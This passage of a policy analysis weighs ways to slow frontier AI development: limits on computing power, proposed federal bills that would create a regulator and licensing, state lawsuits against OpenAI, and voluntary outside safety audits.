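Grace lists limits on the production and sale of computing power as one way to slow AI down. Such limits would apply to anyone who wanted to train a large model, including companies that don't exist yet, such as a start-up formed by OpenAI's best researchers. Nobody would need to sue each new company.

Limiting computing power works only if frontier AI continues to need very large numbers of chips. If researchers everywhere made efficiency gains like those Z.ai reports for GLM-5.4, a limit that stopped all frontier training this year would miss some of it next year, and regulators would have to lower it repeatedly. Enforcement is easier at the start of the supply chain, because few companies can make advanced chips. But a limit on new chips would not affect existing data centers, and China is building up its own production, which American rules could slow but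 not end.

### Rules for every developer

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills to regulate all frontier developers: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need a license before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so cases like the one in San Francisco could continue.

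The main advantage of such rules is that moving people and chips to another American company would no longer get around them. If Amazon had to pass the same tests as Anthropic, it would gain much less by hiring Anthropic's researchers to build a model that Anthropic couldn't release. The rules would also apply to a newcomer once its model was advanced enough.

Unlike this lawsuit, the states' lawsuits target only OpenAI. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight other states sued to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI responded to Florida that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", Claims Journal reported. OpenAI benefits from that position, but it is right that an order against it alone would leave others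 at the frontier. Anthropic and Google would be in front, and they are at most a few months behind OpenAI on any measure.

Rules for every developer would work only if a regulator could recognize a dangerous model before it did harm, and if the government would block it even when a powerful company objected. The rules could also discourage new companies, since a start-up with fifty employees can't afford as many tests and lawyers as Google, and the established leaders would then face fewer challengers. This may help slow progress at the frontier, but it would be bad for customers and would leave more power with companies that earned an overall grade of C+ at best in the Index.

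Requiring a license to release a model also restricts developers less than banning development, because they can continue their research while they wait for approval, as OpenAI presumably did before the full launch of GPT-5.6. The plaintiffs' order would cover that research, but only at five companies. To cover it at every developer above a certain level, Congress would have to regulate training and internal use, and inspectors would need access to systems that the companies now keep secret.

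The existing federal arrangements depend on the developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on September 29 that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, EconoTimes reported. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors can't stop a company from training a model, but their reports could give a future regulator, or the judge in San Francisco, much better evidence about which developers have their systems under control.
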